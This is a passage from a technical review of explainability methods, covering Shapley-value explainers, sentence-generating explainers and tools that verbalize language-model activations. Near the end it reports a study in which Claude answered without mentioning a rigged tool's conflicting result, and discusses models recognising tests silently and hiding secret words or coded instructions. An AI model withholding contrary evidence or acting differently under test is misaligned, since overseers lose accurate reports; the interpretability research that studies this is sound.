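The surrogate gives the background half the credit because a dark background reveals that the X-ray has a marker. Jethani and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the scores reflect the information that each feature carries. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, also prefer this kind of removal, because the alternatives can give the backbone feature combinations that never occur in real data. But the background's score would mislead somebody looking for shortcuts, since changing the background would not change this classifier's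 diagnosis.

Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) claim in *GRAIL* that the choice of what counts as absent "is the explanation". GRAIL explains classifiers of heartbeats and other time series, and it replaces each hidden stretch of signal with a realistic generated one. On synthetic signals, its scores correlated with the classifier's response at 0.872 when the test replaced stretches in the same way, but at −0.184 when the test spliced in unrealistic replacements. Integrated gradients, which does not use GRAIL's generator, showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of −0.288 and 0.568. The same test can therefore favour either method, depending on how it removes evidence.

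The choice of removal method does not always matter this much. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried six removal methods on a model that answers questions about pictures, and used the Shapley values to calculate one summary score per question. The ranking of 100 questions by this score was nearly the same for every method, with correlations of at least 0.947 between their preferred method and the others. The level of the scores did change with the method, and the scores for individual words and regions may still vary even when the summary is stable.

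### How close the estimates come

On tabular data, researchers can measure the error directly. Jethani and colleagues did this for FastSHAP on four datasets with 12 to 96 features, using KernelSHAP run to convergence as the reference. On three of the datasets, ordinary KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model to match the accuracy of a single FastSHAP pass. The best sampling method needed at least 200 runs on each of the four.

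They could not do this for pictures, so they hid and revealed pixels instead, a kind of test that defining the target in advance was supposed to make unnecessary. On a 10-class subset of ImageNet, hiding the pixels that FastSHAP ranked highest left an average accuracy of 0.51, about the same as Grad-CAM's 0.52. Revealing them gave 0.79, slightly worse than the 0.82 of KernelSHAP with the same surrogate. The gain in speed was much clearer. After 146 minutes of training, FastSHAP explained 1,000 pictures in about two seconds, while KernelSHAP with the surrogate took almost ten hours.

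Covert and colleagues compared ViT Shapley with KernelSHAP on pictures, and KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 runs per picture to match its accuracy. ViT Shapley also did well when they deleted patches from X-rays of bones and joints, starting with the patches it ranked most important. The classifier's average probability for the true class during deletion was 0.307, lower than the 0.537 for the next best method. The deletion test was not neutral, because the explainer had been trained against the same fine-tuned classifier.

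They also prove a limit on the explainer's average error:

average distance from the exact values ≤ √(2 × H × (L − L*))

L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss of the exact Shapley values, and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*d* − 1), or about 5.9 for 196 patches. In the two-region example, H is 1 and L* is 0.0025. An explainer that gave A 0.65 and B 0.15 would have a loss of 0.0125, so the limit is √0.02, or about 0.14, which equals its actual error. The proof shows that reducing the loss is a sensible way to train, but it is less useful for checking a finished explainer, because L* is unknown for real pictures and the limit applies only to the average over inputs.

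*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to networks that predict physical processes such as air flow. The measuring points can vary from one input to the next, so the explainer produces a continuous map of importance and adds it up over any region. For a simple equation of fluid flow, the paper compared the explainer with a reference estimate that took 300,000 backbone runs. The correlation was 0.995 on a grid of 64 points, 0.985 on 256 and 0.900 on 1,024. On the finest grid, KernelSHAP with 2,048 runs reached only 0.050. Integrated gradients reached 0.958 there, higher than both, but returned only zeros when the task was to explain a yes-or-no outcome.

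Some physical equations have an exact solution, so the explainer can be checked against it without sampling. The explainer matched the exact answer for the spread of heat. For a substance carried by a current, all the importance should lie at the upstream point it came from. The explainer highlighted this point, but its largest spike was at the destination. Stiller and colleagues attribute the spike to connections in the backbone that copy the input directly to the output. If they are right, the explainer accurately reflected a flaw in the backbone. But the explainer has the same type of architecture, so it might have produced the spike itself.

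Training the explainer took more computation than it saved until it had produced 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the method it replaced. Stiller and colleagues accept that few people outside industry need that many explanations of a model that doesn't change.

### Errors without a warning

Even in theory, FastSHAP is guaranteed to give exact values only for inputs like those it trained on. If an X-ray comes from a new type of scanner, the explainer will still produce scores, and the shift will still make them add up to the correct total. That total is therefore no evidence that the individual scores are right.

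GRAIL provides an example. Its full calculation takes seconds per signal, so Menadjiev and colleagues trained two fast explainers to replace it. One learned from the full calculation's scores and also received a quick measurement of how the classifier responds to the signal in question. On heartbeats, its correlation with the classifier's response was 0.776, compared with 0.828 for the full calculation. On synthetic signals, the loss was much larger, from 0.872 to 0.556. (The main text gives these last two figures for heartbeats, but they match the table's row for synthetic signals.)

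The other explainer used FastSHAP's loss and had no such measurement. On synthetic signals its correlation was −0.183, meaning it tended to rank the regions backwards, while the full calculation reached 0.620. Yet the region scores from both fast explainers added up almost exactly to the right total. Menadjiev and colleagues suspected that the FastSHAP-style explainer had trained with the wrong removal method, but correcting this left the correlation at −0.195. They conclude that the synthetic signals have too little structure for a single pass to learn. That can't be the full explanation, because their other fast explainer did much better on synthetic signals.

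FastSHAP takes only the input, so, like P-TAME, it goes out of date if the classifier changes. The shift would hide this by spreading any change in the total evenly over all the features. Users could detect the mismatch by running the new classifier on random sets of visible features and comparing its outputs with the sums of those features' scores. This takes many runs, so it is more practical as a regular spot check than as a test of every explanation.

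### What an exact value leaves out

Even a perfect explainer would leave some questions unanswered. Here are three classifiers for which A and B have identical Shapley values:

| How the classifier uses the regions | Neither visible | A only | B only | Both | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds separately | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| It needs both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
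| Either is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A doctor might want to know whether the diagnosis would hold without region A. Hiding A lowers the output to 0.5 in the first row and 0.1 in the second, and has no effect in the third, but the Shapley values are the same in all three. Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values cannot distinguish features that work only together from features that duplicate each other, because they divide the effect of every interaction equally among the features involved.

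To check whether Shapley values oversimplify a network, Enouen and Liu propose training an additive model, which handles each feature separately and sums the results, on the same task. If the additive model is about as accurate as the network being explained, Shapley values should generally be safe to use. On photographs of 200 bird species, an additive model reached 33.2% accuracy and an ordinary convolutional network 65.0%. Letting the additive model look at blocks of three by three patches raised its accuracy only to 46.8%. They take this as strong evidence that Shapley values oversimplify the network, though they acknowledge that a better additive model might narrow the gap.

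OperatorSHAP's results support them more directly. For a model of shallow water on a grid of 64 points, its scores had a correlation of 0.996 with the reference Shapley values, but they accounted for only 57% of the variation in the backbone's output when regions were added or removed. Even nearly accurate Shapley values therefore missed much of the backbone's behavior.

One remedy is to give interactions their own scores. InstaSHAP trains an additive model whose parts directly provide the Shapley values, and it can include parts for pairs or larger groups of features. It estimated Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP on synthetic data with ten features. ViaSHAP computes its prediction by adding up the scores.

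### Testing whether a model looks at the picture

Another remedy is to choose an output that fits the question. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues wanted to know whether vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use the picture. Such a model may call a banana yellow when the one in the picture isn't. They therefore divided up how far the input moves the model towards the answer it would give from the text alone, rather than dividing up the probability of an answer. A word or image region gets a positive score if it moves the model towards that text-only answer and a negative score if it moves the model away. Their summary score is the average for the words, minus credit for image regions that move the model away.

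An adapted version of FastSHAP avoids running a large model on fresh random subsets at every training step, which would take too much computation. Its explainer takes the frozen model's activations as input and is trained on precomputed KernelSHAP estimates. It takes 0.13 seconds per question, compared with 23.37 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 runs, and its summary scores have a correlation of about 0.99 with KernelSHAP's. KernelSHAP with 200 runs is slightly more accurate than the explainer but takes 3.3 seconds.

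They tested nine models on pictures that contradict common sense. Accuracy was 96% for the tenth of answers with the lowest scores and 15% for the tenth with the highest. The score separated wrong answers from right ones at 0.835, where 0.5 is chance. On two sets of ordinary pictures, tested with only one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were lower, at 0.631 and 0.640. The explainer covers only that model, so the result for all nine is evidence for the score rather than for the explainer.

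Training eight models to lower the score raised their accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points. This training didn't use the explainer either, because with only two features, the whole text and the whole picture, four runs of the model give exact Shapley values by the same arithmetic as for regions A and B. The explainer did guide a search for better instructions to put before each question, which corrected 113 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 374 wrong answers. That figure doesn't show how many right answers the search would have made wrong. A high score isn't always a fault, since a model asked what colour people associate with stop signs should answer from language, whatever the picture shows.

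## Explainers that write a sentence to justify a decision

Heat maps and Shapley values can show that a region of a picture mattered, but not what about it mattered. Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, describe a classifier that mistook a leatherback turtle for a volcano. Standard heat maps showed at most that the classifier had focused on the main object. Their system generated a sentence that mentioned a bright red glow like that of lava, and they concluded that changes in colour can fool this classifier.

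People also normally explain decisions to each other in sentences. Camburu adds that users can understand a sentence without learning a new format, and that training examples are simpler to collect because people find free text easier to write than formal notation. Most text explainers have learned from such examples, and this is also their main weakness.

### Generators that learn from human sentences

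*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) introduced an influential early system, using 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The system was meant to write a sentence that is both true of the photograph and specific to the species. "A large bird with a white neck" could describe a western grebe or an albatross, but a red eye tells them apart.

The generator is a recurrent network that writes one word at a time. It reads 8,192 features from a pretrained bird classifier, together with the predicted species. Its training loss has two parts. The first rewards the generator for giving a high probability to each word of a human-written sentence about the photograph. For the second, the generator writes its own sentence, and another network predicts the species from that sentence alone. The reward is the probability that this network gives to the correct species.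 Gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of a word, so training makes each sampled sentence more likely in proportion to its reward.

Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system on 91 photographs. The full version did best, with an average rank of 2.78. A version given only the species came second, at 2.92, and one given only the photograph averaged 3.11. Much of what makes these sentences sound like good explanations therefore comes from general knowledge about the species. This knowledge can also override the picture. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the generator a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", it described the bunting's red belly and blue head, which weren't in the photograph.

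*Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) followed this up by using another model to locate each phrase of the explanation in the picture. This can catch a red belly that the generator made up, but not a real one that the classifier ignored.

Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this limit by distinguishing introspection, which explains how a model arrived at its output, from justification, which explains how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justification because they thought non-experts would find it more useful. The people who wrote their training sentences were only describing the birds, not writing explanations.

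Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected sentences that people wrote as explanations. For photographs of activities, annotators saw the correct activity and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because". For questions about pictures, they justified an answer they were given. The two datasets together contain about 96,000 explanations.

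The system first answers the question, then combines the picture, question and answer into a 14 × 14 pointing map and writes a sentence from the features in the highlighted cells. It learns to make the map only from the sentences and answers, without any human-drawn maps. The map shows which parts of the picture the sentence generator used, but the answering network has its own attention map, and the two need not match. Human judges compared the system's sentences with human ones only for questions the system had answered correctly, so the comparison left out its mistakes, which developers most need to understand.

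Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to tie the sentence more closely to the model. Their controller predicts a car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam video, using an attention map to weight the parts of each frame. They call an explanation introspective if it is based on the system's internal state, and a rationalisation if it only justifies the behaviour afterwards. They compared three generators, all of which also receive the controller's predictions:

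- **Strong alignment.** The generator reads video features that the controller's attention has already weighted.
- **Weak alignment.** The generator has its own attention map, and training penalises differences from the controller's map.
- **Rationalisation.** The generator has its own attention map and no such penalty.

The penalty is the sum of α × log(α/β) over all regions, where α is the controller's weight for a region and β is the generator's. Suppose the controller puts 0.8 of its attention on a traffic light and 0.2 on the road. The penalty is 0 if the generator uses the same weights, and about 0.83 if it reverses them.

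Alignment limits which parts of the scene the reason can come from, but the generator can still give the wrong reason. If the controller attends to a junction where another car is braking at a red light, it may be responding to the brake lights while the generator writes "because the light is red". The training sentences encourage this error because they explain a human driver's actions, not the controller's. Annotators wrote them for 77 hours of human driving, imagining themselves as driving instructors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences are often rationalisations and that nobody can write down the controller's true reasons. They report that alignment generally improved the explanations, as measured by how closely they matched the human rationalisations.

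Sammani and Deligiannis describe NLX-GPT, released in 2022, as a single language model that writes the answer and the explanation as one stream of text, so that both should come from the same reasoning, though sharing a network doesn't guarantee this. The answer comes first, so the words of the explanation cannot have influenced it, and training still rewards explanations that match the annotators' sentences. In *Uni-NLX*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023) then trained one model for several explanation tasks at once.

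| System | What is frozen | What the generator reads | Whose sentences it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendricks and colleagues | The pretrained classifier | Classifier's features and predicted species | People describing birds |
| Park and colleagues | The answering network in some versions for questions, nothing for activities | Features of the picture, question and answer | People justifying a given answer |
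| Kim and colleagues | Nothing, according to their combined loss | Video features and the controller's predictions | Observers of human drivers |
| NLX-GPT | No separate answering model to freeze | Features of the picture and any question | People justifying a given answer |

### How training can penalise the true explanation

Suppose that engineers train a generator on radiologists' sentences to explain the pneumonia classifier that relies on a metal marker. Each training step pushes the generator towards the radiologist's reason:

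1. The generator reads the classifier's features and diagnosis for an X-ray that shows both a marker and fluid in the lung. The radiologist's sentence for this X-ray blames the fluid.
2. The loss for each word is again the cross-entropy, this time based on the probability that the generator gave to the radiologist's word. If the generator gives "fluid" a probability of 0.9, the loss for that word is about 0.11. If it expects "marker" and gives "fluid" only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.
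3. Training adjusts the generator to reduce the loss, which makes the true explanation less likely.

The loss does not depend on what the classifier relied on to make its decision. If engineers retrained the classifier to rely on the fluid, the radiologist's sentence would be the same, and so would the loss for any given output.

Wrong decisions are even harder to explain, because annotators usually justify the correct label. An annotator who sees a turtle won't explain why it is a volcano, even if the classifier calls it one. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) points out that full supervision would need human explanations for every combination of right and wrong predictions, and that these combinations differ between classifiers.

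Sentences written to justify a classifier's decision can have little to do with that particular classifier. Sammani and Deligiannis tested NLX-GPT as a baseline for explaining many image classifiers. One of their measures was CLIP-Score, which uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to measure how well a sentence fits a picture. NLX-GPT scored exactly 28.53 for all five classifiers in their main table, which include convolutional networks and transformers, probably because it wrote the same sentences whichever classifier it was meant to explain.

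### Looking for contradictions

It is difficult to compare a sentence with a network's computation, but much easier to compare two sentences. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for inputs that would make a model contradict its own explanations. The model they tested reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. It first writes an explanation, and a separate network then predicts the label from the explanation alone. The test has four steps:

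1. Train a reverse network to guess the hypothesis from the premise and the explanation.
2. Turn one of the model's explanations into a contradictory one, by deleting "not" or by changing a stock phrase. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Give the contradictory explanation to the reverse network, which proposes a new hypothesis.
4. Run the original model on the new hypothesis and check whether it writes one of the contradictory explanations word for word.

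Camburu and colleagues started from 9,824 test examples and found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, 540 of them distinct. They checked 100 of these by hand and judged the new hypothesis realistic in 82, which implies about 443 realistic pairs, a success rate of 4.51%. For two inputs about the same snowboarder, the model wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" and "Snowboarding is not done outside". The method misses any contradiction that uses different wording, so the true rate is probably higher. Three searches by hand found no contradictions, which suggests that ordinary testing would miss most of them.

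A model's explanations can contradict each other and still be faithful. The model might detect a dog when answering one question about a picture and miss it when answering another. Each explanation would then accurately describe how the model reached its answer, and the error would be in the decision. This is a serious possibility for the model that Camburu and colleagues tested, because its labels depended on its explanations. Its contradictions are therefore better evidence of poor reasoning than of unfaithful explanations.

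Consistency doesn't prove faithfulness either. A generator that cites fluid in the lung for every pneumonia diagnosis will never produce contradictory explanations, even if the classifier always relies on the marker.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

Simulatability is the extent to which an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output. The observer is often another model, called a simulator. An explanation can score well just by giving away the answer, as in "This is pneumonia because it looks like pneumonia." *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a correction. It splits the decisions into two groups, according to whether the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. For each group, it calculates how much the explanation improves the simulator's accuracy over the input alone, and then it takes the plain average of the two results. Here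 is an invented example with 100 decisions:

| Group | Decisions | Right from the input alone | Right from input and explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation gives away the output | 80 | 50 | 80 | +37.5 points |
| Explanation does not | 20 | 12 | 11 | −5 points |
| All decisions | 100 | 62 | 91 | +29 points |

The ordinary score is a gain of 29 points. The adjusted score is (37.5 − 5) / 2, or 16.25 points, because it weights the smaller and larger groups equally. The adjustment does not penalize leakage itself, which is sensible because a good reason often points to the answer.

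WeNLEX, the chest X-ray explainer by Rio-Torto and colleagues, shows why the adjustment matters. In the version with a frozen classifier, the simulator predicted the classifier's diagnosis 82.47% of the time from the X-ray alone, 88.82% from the X-ray and the explanation, and 90.46% from the explanation alone. Adding the X-ray to the explanation made the predictions slightly worse, so the explanations probably revealed many of the diagnoses. Rio-Torto and colleagues do not adjust for this.

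A false explanation can get a high score even after the adjustment. A sentence about fluid in the lung helps an observer predict "pneumonia" whether the classifier used the fluid or the marker. Telling these cases apart would require the observer to predict what the classifier does after somebody paints over the marker.

### Giving the generator the model's own evidence

Another response is to identify the parts of the input that mattered and make the generator write about them. *Faithful Attention Explainer* (Rong, Scheerer and Kasneci, 2024) does this for images. Its generator reads feature maps from the classifier and uses an attention map to choose a region for each word. Users can replace this attention map with a Grad-CAM heat map, which forces the generator to describe the region Grad-CAM highlights.

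They measured a faithful explanation rate on the bird photographs. For each photograph, they found the part of the bird closest to the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map. A sentence scores zero if it doesn't mention this part. Otherwise, its score depends on how well its wording matches what people wrote about the part. The average was 39.42 without the Grad-CAM map and 44.33 with it. An older captioning network scored 37.43 and 38.54, respectively.

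This improvement is modest, and the test favours the guided sentences because Grad-CAM also determined what they should mention. The generator also accepts maps of where people looked and describes those regions just as fluently. Because it puts a highlighted region into words, its explanation can be no more faithful than the map.

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to language models in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*. They first trained a model to predict only labels, and used its attention weights to pick out the most important words or pairs of words. They linked these in a graph and added a layer that passes information along the links, then fine-tuned the whole model to write both a label and an explanation. Faithfulness improved by up to 12.18% over the baselines.

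But the highlighted words come from the model before this last round of training, and that training may change how the model reaches its decisions. The graph encourages the final model to use the same words but doesn't ensure that it does. The final training still rewards explanations that match human-written ones, so the problem with the radiologist's sentence remains, although the generator now has better information.

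### Explaining classifiers without human-written explanations

If human explanations cause the problem, one solution is to do without them. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) describes a method that works with any standard convolutional classifier. The method examines what in the image activates the classifier's neurons, organises the findings into a simple structure and uses a large language model to turn that structure into a sentence. The language model still learned from human text, but not from examples of people justifying this classifier's decisions.

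Models trained on both pictures and text are easier to explain in words because they already connect the two. *Zero-shot Translation of Attention Patterns in VQA Models to Natural Language* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to translate a question-answering model's attention into text without any training. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) expresses CLIP's predictions in terms of named concepts while maintaining accuracy. An ordinary image classifier represents its classes only as numbered outputs, so it first needs a link to language.

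Sammani and Deligiannis build this link from the classifier's last layer, which stores one list of weights for each class. They train a small network to convert a phrase such as "an image of a goldfish" into the classifier's weights for goldfish. Training takes about ten seconds and leaves the classifier unchanged. The small network can then convert any other phrase into the same form, so it can be compared with a picture's features. A frozen language model proposes possible next words, and a short learned prefix steers it towards words that fit those features. This produces several sentences, and the program keeps the one with the highest CLIP-Score.

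The link is only approximate. Sammani and Deligiannis left 100 of the 1,000 classes out of training and predicted the weights for those classes from their names. ResNet-50 then correctly classified 33.28% of pictures from those classes, which is far better than chance, but many translations could still be wrong. One explanation described a tree frog as having "its head covered by a green lizard".

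The new method's sentences scored 30.56 on CLIP-Score for ResNet-50, compared with 28.53 for NLX-GPT's. However, the method also used CLIP-Score to select its sentences, and CLIP-Score measures whether a sentence fits the picture, not whether it fits the classifier's reasons. A second test uses an image generator to draw a picture from the sentence, then compares the classifier's features for this picture with those for the original. On this test, the new method barely beat NLX-GPT for ResNet-50, by 0.708 to 0.703, and lost for the transformer DINOv2-B, by 0.314 to 0.362. These results are good evidence that a method can write relevant sentences without human explanations, but weak evidence that the sentences are faithful.

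A method that matches text to all of a picture's features tends to describe whatever is prominent. In an example from *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025), a classifier labelled a picture "cat", and an earlier method called Text-To-Concept gave the explanation "cushions". The paper's method, TEXTER, identifies the six neurons that contributed most to the decision and generates an artificial picture that activates them strongly. It then searches 130 phrases written by language models for the ones that best match this picture. For the cat, it chose "whisker spots".

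ResNet-50 gave the artificial pictures the same label as the originals 92% of the time, so the pictures preserved information the network used. For a vision transformer, the figure was only 11%, but adding a network that separates mixed features raised it to 99%. The evidence for the phrases is weaker, because the main comparison scored every method by how well its phrases matched TEXTER's artificial pictures.

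The same researchers later acknowledged that these pictures can include things that played no part in the decision. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026), they propose FaithTrace, which measures how each phrase affects the classifier's output. FaithTrace first finds the direction in which the picture's features would have to move to match the phrase better. It then calculates how fast the score for the predicted class would rise along that direction:

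influence = (gradient of the class score) · (direction for the phrase)

Suppose the features have two dimensions, and the gradient of the score for "brambling", a kind of finch, is (3, 0.2). If the direction for "orange plumage" is (0.8, 0.6), its influence is 3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.52. If the direction for "birdseed" is (0, 1), its influence is 0.2. FaithTrace would therefore choose the plumage, even if the seeds take up more of the picture.

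On ResNet-50, FaithTrace's top phrase had a negative influence on the prediction for 3.6% of pictures, compared with 25.4% for TEXTER and 39.0% for Text-To-Concept. But FaithTrace selects the phrase with the greatest influence from the same list as the other methods, so none of them could have beaten it on this measure. A second test moved the features further and measured the predicted class's lead over the next-highest class. On ResNet-50, FaithTrace increased this lead about three times as much as TEXTER did. This is somewhat better evidence, but the test uses the same translation from phrases to directions, so it would not reveal errors in that translation.

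A feature that would raise a score also may not be what raised it for a particular picture. Of FaithTrace's 130 candidate phrases, 100 come from a language model given only the name of the class. A typical feature of the class could have a strong influence even if the picture doesn't show it.

FaithTrace can still suggest useful hypotheses. When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, FaithTrace gave the explanation "wetland habitat", and most training pictures of that heron show wetlands. Developers could test whether the background caused the mistake by changing it and running the classifier again.

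WeNLEX is a compromise that uses five human-written sentences per diagnosis. The generator learns from these sentences how an explanation should sound, but not what to write about a particular X-ray. To keep the explanation tied to the classifier, another network turns each generated sentence into an artificial X-ray. Training rewards the generator if the classifier's features and diagnosis for the artificial X-ray resemble those for the original. The classifier can be frozen or trained jointly.

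To test faithfulness, Rio-Torto and colleagues had another model find the region that each sentence describes. They then hid this region and recorded how often the classifier changed its diagnosis and how much its raw score changed.

| Training | Classifier | Diagnoses that changed | Change in raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sentence for every example | Trained jointly | 97.63% | 0.565 |
| Five sentences per diagnosis, no artificial X-rays | Frozen | 91.95% | 0.319 |
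| Five sentences per diagnosis, with artificial X-rays | Frozen | 91.48% | 0.333 |
| Five sentences per diagnosis, with artificial X-rays | Trained jointly | 95.65% | 0.320 |

The explainer that learned from human sentences for every example did best on both measures, contrary to the argument against human explanations. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because joint training produced a different classifier. But the two versions with a frozen classifier explain the same classifier, and between them the artificial X-rays made almost no difference. Hiding part of the X-ray changed more than 90% of diagnoses in every version, so the classifier may just react badly to X-rays with missing regions. Hiding random regions of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on the sentence.

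WeNLEX's training also checks only a list of 768 numbers that represents the sentence, not the words a doctor reads. The system creates the artificial X-ray from these numbers and turns them into words only after training. The numbers could therefore carry details about the original X-ray that help to recreate the classifier's features but never appear in the words.

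## Explainers that describe a language model's activations in words

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one, but its answer may leave out what matters. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a code tool they had rigged to return 492. Claude had instructions to report results accurately, but it answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result.

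A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation from another model, the target model, as input and describes it in words. Researchers hope to use it to learn things that the target model doesn't say. Anthropic argues for verbalizers mainly as an aid to safety testing. If a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how the model would behave in real use. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) argues more generally that activations give more direct access to a model's reasoning than its written explanations do, because the model computes its answers from them.

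Earlier methods of reading activations each give limited information. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one property, such as whether a review is positive, so researchers find only what they thought to look for. The logit lens turns an activation into probabilities for the next token, which gives a word or two at most. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation down into features from a large learned dictionary, but a person or another model then has to work out what each feature means.

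### Inserting an activation into a prompt

The simplest verbalizer is the target model itself, without any further training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed a general method:

1. Run the model on a source text and copy the activation at one layer and one token position.
2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder in it, such as "Tell me facts about X".
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but put the copied activation in place of the one at the placeholder.
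4. Let the model continue writing.

The second prompt doesn't contain the source text, so anything the model writes about that text has to come through the copied activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this to trace how a model processes the last word of "Alexander the Great". As they copied activations from deeper layers, the descriptions changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. On twelve tasks about facts and common sense, the method was significantly better than probes on six and about as good on five, although only the probes had training data.

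However, the model keeps computing after the insertion and can add facts that the activation did not encode, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. If the prompt is "The capital of X is" and the activation encodes only "France", the second run could still produce "Paris". A correct answer therefore shows only that the later layers can get the information from the activation, which may not have held all of it.

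SelfIE works in much the same way. Its prompt consists of five placeholders followed by the start of a reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". Chen and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote more than the activation seemed to contain, because each word it wrote suggested further words. They therefore gave every word a relevancy score:

relevancy = probability of the word with the activation inserted − probability without it

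Both probabilities are conditional on the earlier words of the description. Suppose the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If inserting the activation raises the probability of "Everest" from 0.05 to 0.85, that word scores 0.80 and probably comes from the activation. If it raises the probability of "attraction" only from 0.90 to 0.92, that word scores 0.02 and probably appears because it is a likely way to end the sentence.

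Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on stories from a text-based game. They asked the model which of two states an object was in, and it chose correctly 60–80% of the time, depending on the layer. That accuracy was about as good as a probe's after training on 100 examples, and they concluded that the descriptions are faithful. This conclusion is too strong, because guessing would be right about half the time and choosing between two options is much easier than writing an accurate description from scratch.

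### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Ordinary language models are trained to process text, not activations copied from the middle of another run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this mismatch as a central problem with Patchscopes and similar methods, and presents LatentQA as a solution. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers so that it could answer open-ended questions about new activations.

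Training of this kind needs correct answers, which nobody can look up in an activation, so Pan and colleagues took them from the source text. Another language model writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about how the assistant will behave. The target model then processes a conversation under that instruction, and the verbalizer learns to answer the questions from the target model's activations. Some examples include only activations from the user's message or the assistant's reply, so the verbalizer has to infer the instruction from its effect on those activations.

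In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues extended this training to about a million examples in *Activation Oracles*. They kept Pan and colleagues' questions and added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. They also added a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts the tokens before or after them. The variety of the examples helped as well as their number. With the total held at 400,000, replacing some of the questions with this prediction task still improved most results.

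Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle could reveal secrets that appear nowhere in the text. They used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo. Each version gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", but never states it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma. When they asked it directly for the secret word, it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In a second test, on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that follows coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. On two of three such tests, the oracle also did at least as well as the best method that only prompts the model being tested.

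In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave a model only the sentence "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for details such as her favourite food. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The fine-tuned open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of what the models could report. But the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, which suggests that the knowledge was fragile and may not have been clearly present in the activations.

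These results are good evidence that activations can carry information absent from the prompt and that a trained explainer can put some of it into words. They are less encouraging for someone who doesn't already know the secret, because the oracle answered wrongly almost four times out of five in the Taboo test. Karvonen and colleagues note that it was not trained to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when it has little evidence.

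### How a natural language autoencoder works

An investigator who uses an oracle also has to know what to ask, which can be difficult at the start of an audit, when nobody has a precise theory of why the model behaved strangely. A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" could say yes because that answer sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to describe an activation without being asked a question, and to learn from activations for which nobody knows the correct description.

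An autoencoder compresses its input and tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. In an NLA, the compressed version is ordinary text. The system uses three copies of one language model. The first is the frozen target model, which supplies the activations, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The second is the verbalizer, which receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The third is the reconstructor, which produces a new activation from this description alone. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the original activation came from.

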